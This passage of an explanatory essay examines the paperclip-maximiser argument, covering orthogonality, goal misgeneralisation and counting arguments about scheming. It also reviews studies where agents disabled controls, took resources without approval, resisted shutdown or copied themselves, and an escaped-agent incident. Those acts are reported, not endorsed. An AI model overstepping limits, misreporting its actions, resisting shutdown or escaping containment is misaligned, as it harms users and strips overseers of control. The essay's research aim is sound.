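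Bostrom also borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought such a preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, but noted that the man could still be excellent at planning, and that a superintelligence needs only this kind of skill to be dangerous.

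The usual argument that a machine would keep a pointless goal, rather than later think better of it, uses an example that Yudkowsky popularised. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it, because he doesn't want people to die and he can see that he would kill some after taking it. The later Gandhi would be happy with his new desires, but the present Gandhi is the one deciding. Bostrom had made the same point in 2003 when he wrote that a friend who tries to turn himself into somebody who wants to hurt you isn't really your friend.

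The argument works for bad goals too. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would lead to. If it expects to make ten million paperclips by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it will keep its goal.

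Exceptions arise when an agent can best serve its current goal by changing it. In Häggström's example, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser complies, the other machine will make a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain, Kebnekaise. The maximiser agrees because giving up its goal will result in more paperclips. In Bostrom's example, an agent deletes part of its goal because storing that part uses more resources than it is likely to be worth.

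The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that changed its goal for that reason would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this was somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable goal of making paperclips is possible.

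### One kind of intelligence or two?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They also accept the orthogonality thesis. But they deny that these claims together show that AI threatens humanity's existence, because each is true of a different kind of intelligence. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

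A chess program that considers only moves is harmless. To threaten anyone, it would have to reason about things outside the game, but a player that can do that can also ask whether winning matters. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide to lose so that they both enjoy it. Müller and Cannon imagine a much-improved Go program that works out that killing everyone would raise its chances of winning. They ask why it couldn't also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go, and call it arbitrary to assume that it could reach the first conclusion but not the second.

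Häggström agrees that the program could think about either idea, but it might not accept both. A superintelligence can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence stops it from believing this. If the program measures importance only by games won, it will also reject the idea that something matters more than winning.

A machine can judge means by how well they serve its final goal, but to judge the final goal itself it needs some other standard, which the search for better means doesn't supply. This answers the charge that the line between revising means and revising final goals is arbitrary. But Müller and Cannon are right that people revise even their deepest goals, and people are the only general intelligences we have much experience of. Häggström attributes this to confusion, saying that we often don't know what our final goals are, if we have any, so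 we try out different ones and other people easily influence us.

Bostrom made a similar concession in 2003, claiming that his argument about friendship applies to a machine with a clearly identified top goal but not necessarily to people. He thought this was a good reason to give machines such a goal. Companies instead trained today's large AI systems as neural networks, which have no line of code stating a top goal. A trained system might have a muddle of aims, as people do, and change them considerably as it thought about them. That possibility weakens the argument that a machine would keep one pointless goal forever, but the machine might still end up with aims we wouldn't like.

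Müller and Cannon think a highly capable instrumental system could still do very significant damage if badly designed, perhaps on a catastrophic scale. They also say that they may be wrong about the larger argument.

### Would a superior mind discover moral truth?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover by reasoning that killing people for paperclips is wrong, and stop doing it. Bostrom himself expected a superintelligence to be better than people at ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning.

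Häggström points out that moral realism alone wouldn't be enough to make a machine give up a pointless goal. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to learn the moral truth, and knowing it would have to compel the agent to act on it. He calls these three claims together the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers dispute all three. The last is the hardest to believe about a machine, since people often seem to know that something is wrong and do it anyway.

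*The domain of orthogonality* argues that if the whole combination holds, a large part of the graph of goals and intelligence would be empty, contrary to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom defends the thesis by arguing that an agent could plan flawlessly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts fully. This defence relies on his narrow definition of intelligence. Under his broader definition of superintelligence, the machine outperforms people in practically every field, so a moral realist can fairly ask why it would be worse than an ordinary person at grasping moral facts.

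A machine that discovered the moral truth might not save us either. Bostrom considered that if pleasure were the only good, a machine acting on this would turn matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the most efficient arrangement. As a compromise, he suggested reserving the Milky Way for people and converting everything else.

Häggström credits Armstrong with a position between the two extremes. A machine that repeatedly revises its goals as it reflects could settle on almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is right, and on only one if the Tall Order is right. But perhaps it would tend to settle on one of several goals, depending on which it started near, and designers would need to start it near a good one. Nobody has shown that such goals exist. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but gives it some probability, which reduces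 his estimate of the danger without removing it.

### Wouldn't it understand what we meant?

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a more practical objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argued that the scenario needs people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it. He said it also needs a machine that could rewire human brains but would make elementary mistakes about what its makers wanted. Pinker regards working out what a speaker means in context as part of intelligence, so he doesn't think engineers could leave it out by accident.

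He is right that a superintelligence would understand the request. If its makers asked for paperclips, it would know that they wanted a reasonable supply for the office and wanted to stay alive. But understanding an intention is different from adopting it. A fraudster understands that his victim wants a safe pension and uses that knowledge to take the money. A paperclip maximiser could use its knowledge of people's wishes to predict when they would try to switch it off.

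Pinker's objection works better against stories in which the machine takes an instruction too literally. If developers can give a machine the goal of doing what they mean, greater intelligence helps them, because a more intelligent machine is better at working out what they mean. Today's chatbots are some evidence that training can achieve this to a degree. They follow kinds of instruction that were absent from their training, and they follow instructions in other languages even when their instruction training was in English.

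It also matters whether a machine understands people well before its goals become firm. If it does, developers have a chance to train it to care about what it understands. If it doesn't, it may later understand people perfectly and still have no reason to change its goals. Language models learn a great deal about human wishes from text before developers train them to be helpful, so they fit the first case better than the machines Bostrom had in mind in 2003. That makes a crude misunderstanding less likely, but a model could still learn to care about something else that usually goes along with pleasing people.

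### How training can produce the wrong goal

Developers train a neural network by adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its score on examples. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, makes many small changes, each of which should improve the score a little. The score depends on what the network does, so two networks with different goals would get the same score if they behaved the same way on every training example.

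Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in the early 2020s with a video game called CoinRun. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal that its developers didn't intend. This was a small example of an inner alignment failure, because the reward was correct but the agent learned a different goal.

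The researchers mostly fixed the problem by moving the coin to a random place in a couple of per cent of the training levels. This only worked because they knew what had gone wrong, and developers can't include examples of a situation they haven't thought of.

In 2022 Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described the same kind of failure in other systems, including a language model. The model had seen worked examples in which it needed to ask for the values of unknown quantities before doing a sum. When the researchers gave it a sum with no unknowns, it still asked an unnecessary question. Both this failure and the earlier one were far less serious than converting the Earth into paperclips. In each experiment, the system learned something closely related to what its developers wanted, and the mistake did little harm.

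### Yudkowsky and Soares's case

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that these small mismatches would become lethal in a superintelligence. They use natural selection as an analogy. Our ancestors were more likely to survive and have children if they ate energy-rich food, so people evolved to like sweet things. Once people understood enough chemistry, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Someone who knew only that natural selection favours reproduction would have struggled to predict that people would work to make food with less energy in it.

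Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI. Training might reward a system for satisfying its users but leave it with tastes that lead it to satisfy them only under training conditions. A superintelligence would have far more options than it had in training, and the best way to satisfy its tastes might not involve people at all. In that case it would kill us as a side effect, which is how Yudkowsky interprets the paperclip scenario.

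*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* breaks the argument into five steps: a superintelligence will be directed towards goals, training will give it goals that people don't want, it will hide those goals during training, it will pursue them afterwards, and the result will be very bad. If, for example, each step had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would have about a 33% chance of being true. That would be an alarming risk, but well short of the certainty in the book's title.

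*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the book, criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on extended metaphor and offering no theory that data could refute. This seems too harsh about one step, since Langosco's agent did learn the wrong goal and anyone can repeat the experiment, but it is fair about the later steps. No experiment shows that such mismatches get worse as systems become more capable. The analogy with evolution can't show this either, because nobody was watching early humans, noticing that they liked sweetness for its own sake, and changing the process. Developers can do this with AI systems, at least while the systems are too weak to hide what they have learned.

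*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* treats disagreement among people worried about AI as a reason to be wary of assigning high probabilities to disaster. It doesn't count the disagreement as strong evidence against the danger, because the field is young.

### Does counting goals tell us anything?

On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why an AI would pursue something other than what its developers trained it for: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." Their counting argument is that very many goals would produce good behaviour in training but only a few of them are good for people, so training will probably produce a bad one.

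Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticised a version of this reasoning about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. They showed that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. Suppose a network trains on 992 problems that each involve adding two whole numbers from 0 to 9,999. There are 100 million such problems, with 19,999 possible answers to each, so about 10^430,096,561 different rules fit the training problems, and almost all of them give nonsense on the rest. By the same reasoning, the network should memorise its examples and fail on new problems, but in practice it learns to add.

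Tom Goldstein and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that networks can't represent the bad rules. They deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new data. Such networks exist, often very close to the good ones, but ordinary training avoids them. In one example, ordinary training produced a network with 98.5% accuracy on new data.

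Belrose and Pope conclude that it is a mistake to treat every possible outcome of training as equally likely, and they doubt that a network contains a separate "goal slot" that training could fill with almost anything. They think it is more accurate to say that a network learns patterns of behaviour, which people may then describe as pursuing a goal. They imagine a hospital's planning system that generates many plans and chooses the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If it searched harder, it might tell staff to clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. That would be terrible for the patients, but the system wouldn't try to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery permanently.

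They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is much lower than their evidence supports. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is rare. They do offer some positive evidence, including that networks tend to learn rules whose output changes gradually as the input changes, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply when it noticed a chance to escape. But as far as anyone knows, people have no goal slot either, and they still make long and dangerous plans. A machine can also have a bad goal without scheming, as the CoinRun agent did.

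Critics replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training produces a set of weights, and many different sets can carry out the same rule, with more sets for simple rules than for complex ones. Suppose a program consists of 20 binary digits. A simple rule that fixes only five digits leaves 15 free, so 32,768 programs carry it out, compared with 32 for a rule that fixes 15 digits. Counted this way, the simple rule is 1,024 times as common, so it is unsurprising that a network learns addition. In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, a commenter who appears to be the researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a corrected count still predicts bad goals, because a program that must contain a specific goal, such as "be helpful", leaves far fewer digits free than one that can contain any goal.

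The same reply distinguished CoinRun from a superintelligence. Extra training levels taught the game agent to go for the coin because it did not know it was in training. A machine that did know, and that cared about almost anything in the long run, would have a reason to behave perfectly until training was over. Every such goal would then fit the training examples equally well, and more examples would not rule any of them out. The reply conceded that deception takes extra computing, which is a reason not to expect it, and that counting such goals provides negligible evidence unless this kind of scheming is a real possibility for other reasons. Counting therefore can't by itself show that training will produce schemers.

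*Counting arguments in AI safety*, posted in May 2026, uses an old puzzle called Bertrand's paradox to explain why people get such different answers. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle with its corners touching the edge. The chance is 1/3 if you choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The puzzle has no single answer until somebody says how the line is chosen, and questions about a "random" goal likewise have no single answer until somebody says how the goal is chosen.

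One commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of choosing goals. The post's writer replied that most possible sets of DNA for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce blobs of brain, and only a tiny fraction would produce legs. Yet animals as clever as mice commonly have legs, because natural selection favoured having them. Companies that train AI select strongly for systems that people find useful, but nobody yet knows how often that also selects for systems that would leave people alive once the systems no longer needed them.

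## Do today's AI systems behave like paperclip maximisers?

The imagined paperclip maximiser has one fixed goal and judges everything by it. Today's AI agents are language models connected to tools such as a command line or a company's files, and nobody has written a utility function into them. Their aims come partly from training and partly from the instructions, documents and earlier messages in their context. The same agent can order paperclips and then check a spreadsheet. It can also infer that an office needs only a few boxes of paperclips.

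*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models don't start out as optimisers, meaning systems that steer towards whatever scores best on some measure. Developers have to train models to act that way, often by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Developers also have to train models to do what people want, and it isn't clear which kind of training will work better in more powerful systems. A model that understands its instructions may still not follow their spirit. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects stories of AI systems exploiting loopholes, argues that the common sense of recent models often just helps them find cleverer exploits.

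An AI system can use the same means as a paperclip maximiser without having a lasting final goal. For example, an agent might disable a shutdown timer so that it can finish a report, but that doesn't show that it has a goal it would still pursue after the report was done and in every other conversation. An agent with a lasting goal might also be satisfied with a limited amount of what it wants, while a paperclip maximiser never has enough. People often treat evidence of such means, of a lasting goal, or of a goal without limits as proof that a paperclip maximiser is on its way.

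### Shortcuts during a task

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks covering behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-replication and pretending to be aligned. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson used it on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model whose developers had released copies from many stages of training. This let them test one model at 16 stages instead of comparing different models.

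After the developers had trained the model on example answers, 25% of its responses to the 76 tasks contained instrumental reasoning. The rate rose to 38% after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The developers then used reinforcement learning, in which a program checked the model's answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. The rate peaked at 46% after 200 steps of this stage and fell to 12% by the end. For a larger model in the same family, the rate fell from 36% after the first stage to 22% after the last.

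This counts against the simple prediction that more reinforcement learning means more instrumental behaviour, but the evidence is weak. Nine responses counted as instrumental at the end of training, compared with 19 at the start. The paper gives two slightly different sets of p-values for the drop, but all are below 0.05. The language model GPT-4o scored the responses, and a second model agreed with its scores 69% of the time on average and only 55% at the peak, barely better than a coin toss. Alparslan and colleagues also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens (word fragments). If the model had learned to reason for longer, some responses may have been cut off before they showed instrumental behaviour.

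InstrumentalEval assesses models' written answers, and a model can write about escaping without trying to escape. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested the actions of ten models working as agents in simulated computer workspaces. Each of the seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. In one task, the agent has to save a long computation that a cost-control system is about to terminate. It can store the work so far and request more time, or disable the cost controls. Programs checked the state of the workspace afterwards, so the results didn't depend on the agent's own account.

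The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took it in about 17% of their runs and together accounted for two-thirds of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The researchers changed the conditions one at a time to find out what caused the behaviour.

| Change to the task | Change in the rate of shortcuts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
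| Block the official procedure | +15.7 |
| Permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Make the rule about the shortcut vague | +4.8 |
| Describe success as critical | 0.0 |
| Add existential language to the critical version | −0.5 |
| Make a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |

The last row is the best evidence here that the behaviour is instrumental. If the agents had taken shortcuts out of confusion or curiosity, making a shortcut useless shouldn't have mattered much. The dramatic language had almost no effect, so the agents don't seem to have been acting out a story about a desperate machine. Most agents tried the official procedure before they broke the rules. When one task left a team short of 500 computing credits, the model GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team without approval and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall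 and left the task unfinished.

Some agents also gave false accounts of what they had done, and one called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent plans against the users. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, agents took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked, and in 4 when they were also given an approved way to report the obstacle. All the tasks were short and simulated, and the paper, from May 2026, doesn't cover later models.

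*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) found similarly low rates with a different set-up. The researchers had seven models administer a Linux computer, and counted it as power-seeking if a model took more access or resources than a task needed, evaded oversight or resisted termination. In some conditions they threatened to terminate a model that failed too many tests. Across 2,800 tasks, power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5% per model after they corrected for the automated judges' false positives. The judges caught every case when the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, so the low rates probably aren't due to the judges missing power-seeking.

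The low rates depend on what counts as power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues classed resistance to goal modification as a separate kind of misbehaviour and found it more pronounced than power-seeking. Protecting one's goals is on both Omohundro's list of drives and Bostrom's list of convergent means, so a believer in instrumental convergence would want to include those cases in the total. Specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of a task or passes its tests without doing what the task was for, was also more pronounced than power-seeking.

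The most widely reported experiments are about shutdown. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews tests by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which agents resisted deactivation or tried to copy themselves to other machines. He attributes this to agents pursuing a task with access to tools and an understanding of their situation, not to a survival instinct. The tests were adversarial, designed to provoke bad behaviour. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues add that ambiguous instructions may explain much of the resistance in one well-known experiment, where models sabotaged a shutdown during simple mathematics problems. If the instructions don't make clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown takes priority, a model might continue with the problems even if it has no drive to survive.

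### Do models have a lasting goal?

A paperclip maximiser would prefer more paperclips whatever anyone had asked it to do. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for stable preferences of this sort in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and made each model choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, because a model might simply favour whichever option came first. They then fitted a utility function to the choices, treating the utility of each outcome as a random number with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

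P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the two averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A poor fit would mean that no single ranking of outcomes could account for the model's choices.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, preferences were circular, like those of Omohundro's traveller, in less than 1% of sampled triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Larger models also tended to value situations as means, according to how likely they were to lead to good ones.

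Some of the preferences were unpleasant. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also put a lower value on futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. The models moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI non-coercive power, with no trend by model size, but most larger models strongly opposed coercive power.

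A consistent ranking of 500 outcomes is very different from a final goal like the paperclip maximiser's. Anyone with settled tastes has such a ranking, and most people don't try to remake the world to match theirs. To be dangerous in the way the scenario describes, a model would have to act on its ranking without being asked.

Later work has confirmed that models' preferences are consistent, but not that those preferences guide behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure on seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The fitted rankings predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, but the preferences failed to work as incentives in experiments on behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds that consistency also rises with capability when models choose between real-world tasks, but cites other work in which models were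 only moderately consistent and often acted against the values they professed.

Another way to look for a lasting goal is to give an agent nothing to do. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports 18 runs in which agents had no task. They fell into cycles of reflection and planning, and none asked for more capabilities or complained about the limits of its tools. A paperclip maximiser would have started working towards its goal, or at least asked for what it needed. However, 18 runs can't rule out a rare goal, and an agent hiding one would also have made no requests.

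*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal replaces the overall task an agent was given. In one example, an agent that checks answers keeps rejecting the other agents' findings, and the extra revisions can turn a successful job into a failure. This looks a little like Bostrom's 2002 story, where an instrumental goal becomes the final one by mistake, but here the subgoal wastes computing time and lasts no longer than the job.

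### Do they maximise without limit?

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models stop when they should. They used very simple 100-step simulations, with ten runs each for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In one simulation, the model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down, much as a body regulates its temperature. Both models mostly managed this.

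The models did much worse when they had to keep two independent quantities near their targets. They often did well for a while, then pushed one quantity far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini was adding 325 units at a time by step 99, when one quantity was 10,984 above its target of 100. Under the paper's formulas, that step received a reward of 325 for consumption and a penalty of 109,840 for overshooting.

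The models also neglected one goal in favour of another, even when both had diminishing returns and the rules penalised imbalance. Claude 3.5 Haiku had ten units to divide between the goals at each step, and in one run it gave all ten to the same goal from step 11 until the end. A hint about the need for balance improved the results but didn't stop these failures. In a fourth simulation, about harvesting a renewable resource, Haiku took too much and GPT-4o mini took too little.

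Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the failures systematically resemble runaway optimisers, and the models did drive one number up and ignore everything else. But a paperclip maximiser is frightening because it's good at achieving its goal, whereas these models accepted enormous penalties for tiny gains. Each reward appeared separately, with no total, but it's hard to think of a sensible weighting that would justify these trade-offs.

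The paper also considers a more mundane explanation, that the models were copying their own recent behaviour. In the run that ended with 325 units, GPT-4o mini had earlier added 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 in successive steps. After writing those numbers, a language model may continue with 40 regardless of its instructions. Such copying doesn't require a goal, though it could still do a lot of damage if the numbers were doses of a drug.

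It is unclear how often this happens, because the researchers identified the patterns by reading the logs and didn't report overall failure rates. Both models were also small and are now old. The tests do show that a model can handle one limit but fail with two, and that a short test might miss the problem.

### Coherent mistakes and muddled ones

If advanced AI goes wrong, it could consistently pursue the wrong goal or it could just behave erratically. Hägele and colleagues tried to measure which is more common by giving a model the same problem many times and splitting its error into two parts:

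error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose a machine should order 100 boxes of paperclips. If it orders 120 every time, the squared error is 400 and all of it is bias. If it orders 80 half the time and 120 the other half, the squared error is also 400, but the average order is correct, so all of the error is variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

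Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. This pattern also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem, so it can't be explained only by harder problems taking longer.

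Model size had a more mixed effect. Among the Qwen3 models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as scattered as those of smaller models, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (scattered error), which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

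Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is some evidence against the paperclip scenario, which requires a machine that can stick to a plan through millions of steps. The finding need not contradict *Utility Engineering*, because a model can answer short questions about its preferences consistently and still act inconsistently during a long task.

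But error-incoherence is only the share of a model's total error that comes from inconsistent mistakes. A model that makes fewer mistakes of both kinds becomes more incoherent by this measure if its consistent mistakes disappear faster. The researchers also chose tasks with clear right answers, and believe that the training objectives for those tasks were sound. They warn that bias, or consistent error, could come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. Bostrom's version of the paperclip scenario is about that kind of mistake, so the experiments provide the least evidence about the case that worried him.

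Random errors can also be corrected. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts. Averaging is harder for an agent acting in the world, because it usually can't undo a step and try again, but a group of agents that checked one another's work might reduce errors in a similar way.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated what the agents did and why.

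Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of their report, said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that the agents often sought broadly useful things without a specific plan for using them to cheat. For example, they worked hard to get better internet access, and in their written reasoning they described such gains as "a generic capability that might be helpful for the collective". She contrasted this with earlier cases in which a model had cheated on a test by exploiting a particular flaw. If she is right, the agents were gathering resources as Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted, though nobody had told them to.

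The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, who take a very different view. They call the incident "a gross failure of security governance" by OpenAI and deny that it shows an emerging superintelligence. In their view, people imagine a mind at work because AI systems talk like us, and this makes a cybersecurity problem "sound like an awakening".

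Riemer and Peter are right that nothing here requires a superintelligence, and better security might well have contained the agents. But although poor security explains how the agents got out, it does not explain why they tried to, and it would have mattered much less if they had not tried. Cotra's claim is about what the agents were trying to do, so it would hold however poor the security had been.

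Her evidence relies partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect what actually produced their behaviour. Their actions are stronger evidence, because the agents worked steadily over several days to gain capabilities. Because of that sustained effort, the incident also fits poorly with the idea that AI systems fail mainly by being muddled, at least when many of them work together.

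The evaluation had unintentionally given the agents tasks that they couldn't solve legitimately. In *Instrumental Choices*, blocking the official procedure raised the rate of shortcuts more than any other change, so the incident looks like a much larger and more dangerous case of behaviour that researchers had already measured. On that reading, the agents were still trying to succeed at the evaluation. Showing that they had a lasting final goal would require finding them pursuing the same thing after the evaluation ended or during unrelated work. Their search for better internet access also didn't show that they wanted an unlimited amount of anything. But even an agent with a temporary, limited goal can have a use for more resources and more freedom to act, and these agents pursued both while they were only trying to pass a test.

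## How fast could machine intelligence grow?

The paperclip scenario is most dangerous if one system pulls so far ahead that nobody can stop it. Suppose two companies use equally good methods, but one is six months behind the other. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's is 64 times as capable, and a small head start could become a decisive strategic advantage.

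The merger scenario requires machine intelligence to grow more slowly, because people have to keep up with the machines they are joining. Suppose a new brain implant takes five years to design, test and fit. If computers double in capability every year, the ones it connects to will be 32 times as capable by the time anyone uses it, and if they double every month, they will have doubled 60 times. People could upgrade the computers without surgery, but the old implant would still limit their part in the thinking.

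### Good's feedback loop as an equation

I. J. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Whether he was right depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Let I be a machine's intelligence, and suppose it grows at the rate

dI/dt = k × I^r.

The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r sets the strength of the feedback. A machine that becomes twice as intelligent improves 2^r times as fast. The table starts with I = 1 and uses k = 0.5 a year.

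| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The machine improves itself in all three columns, but only the last shows an intelligence explosion. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. With r = 1, every doubling takes about 17 months. With r = 1.5, the first doubling takes 14 months, the second 10 and the third 7. The times keep shrinking at this rate, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

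Real machines improve in separate generations, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives two conditions for such a process to reach infinity. The generation times must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to an infinite one. If every generation takes three months, growth could still be extremely fast, but no gain per generation is large enough to produce a singularity.

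Growth towards a mathematical singularity can also be surprisingly slow. In one of the paper's examples, generation n takes 1/n^1.01 times as long as the first and adds 1/n times as much to the machine's ability. If the first generation takes a year, the singularity arrives after about a century. A year before it does, the machine has been through some 10^200 generations, but its total gain in ability is only about 461 times the gain from the first. In practice, the important factor is how steeply ability rises before physical limits stop it.

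It is also unclear what I measures. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line if you measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so a value of r means little by itself. Economists avoid some of this difficulty by measuring efficiency instead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If I stands for this kind of efficiency, the exponent r is what the paper calls a total elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1%.

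Confusingly, economists also use the letter r for something else. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model a company whose AI does all its research. The quality of its software, S, grows at a rate proportional to

S^(1 + λα − β).

Here λ accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel, α is the share of research that depends on thinking rather than on computing power for experiments, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The exponent in the table corresponds to 1 + λα − β. Davidson and Houlden's r is λα/β, which is roughly the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. The exponent and r are both above 1 when λα is greater than β and below 1 when it is smaller, but they usually differ. With Davidson and Houlden's middle estimates, r is 1.2 and the exponent is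 1.05, so each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before. From here on, "returns to research" means r.

### Kurzweil's curve and its critics

Kurzweil bases his forecast on his law of accelerating returns, which doesn't depend on Good's loop. Under this law, the rate of progress in evolutionary and technological systems itself grows exponentially. He draws the law from history, and argues that whenever one technology nears its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

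Kurzweil adds that the percentage growth rate of computing has itself risen. Suppose the growth rate in the r = 1 column started at 0.5 a year and doubled every two years. Intelligence (I) would reach about 76 in year four and 830 in year five, but it would never become infinite. A smooth curve like this can still reach Kurzweil's singularity, which is a time when machine intelligence far exceeds all human brainpower combined.

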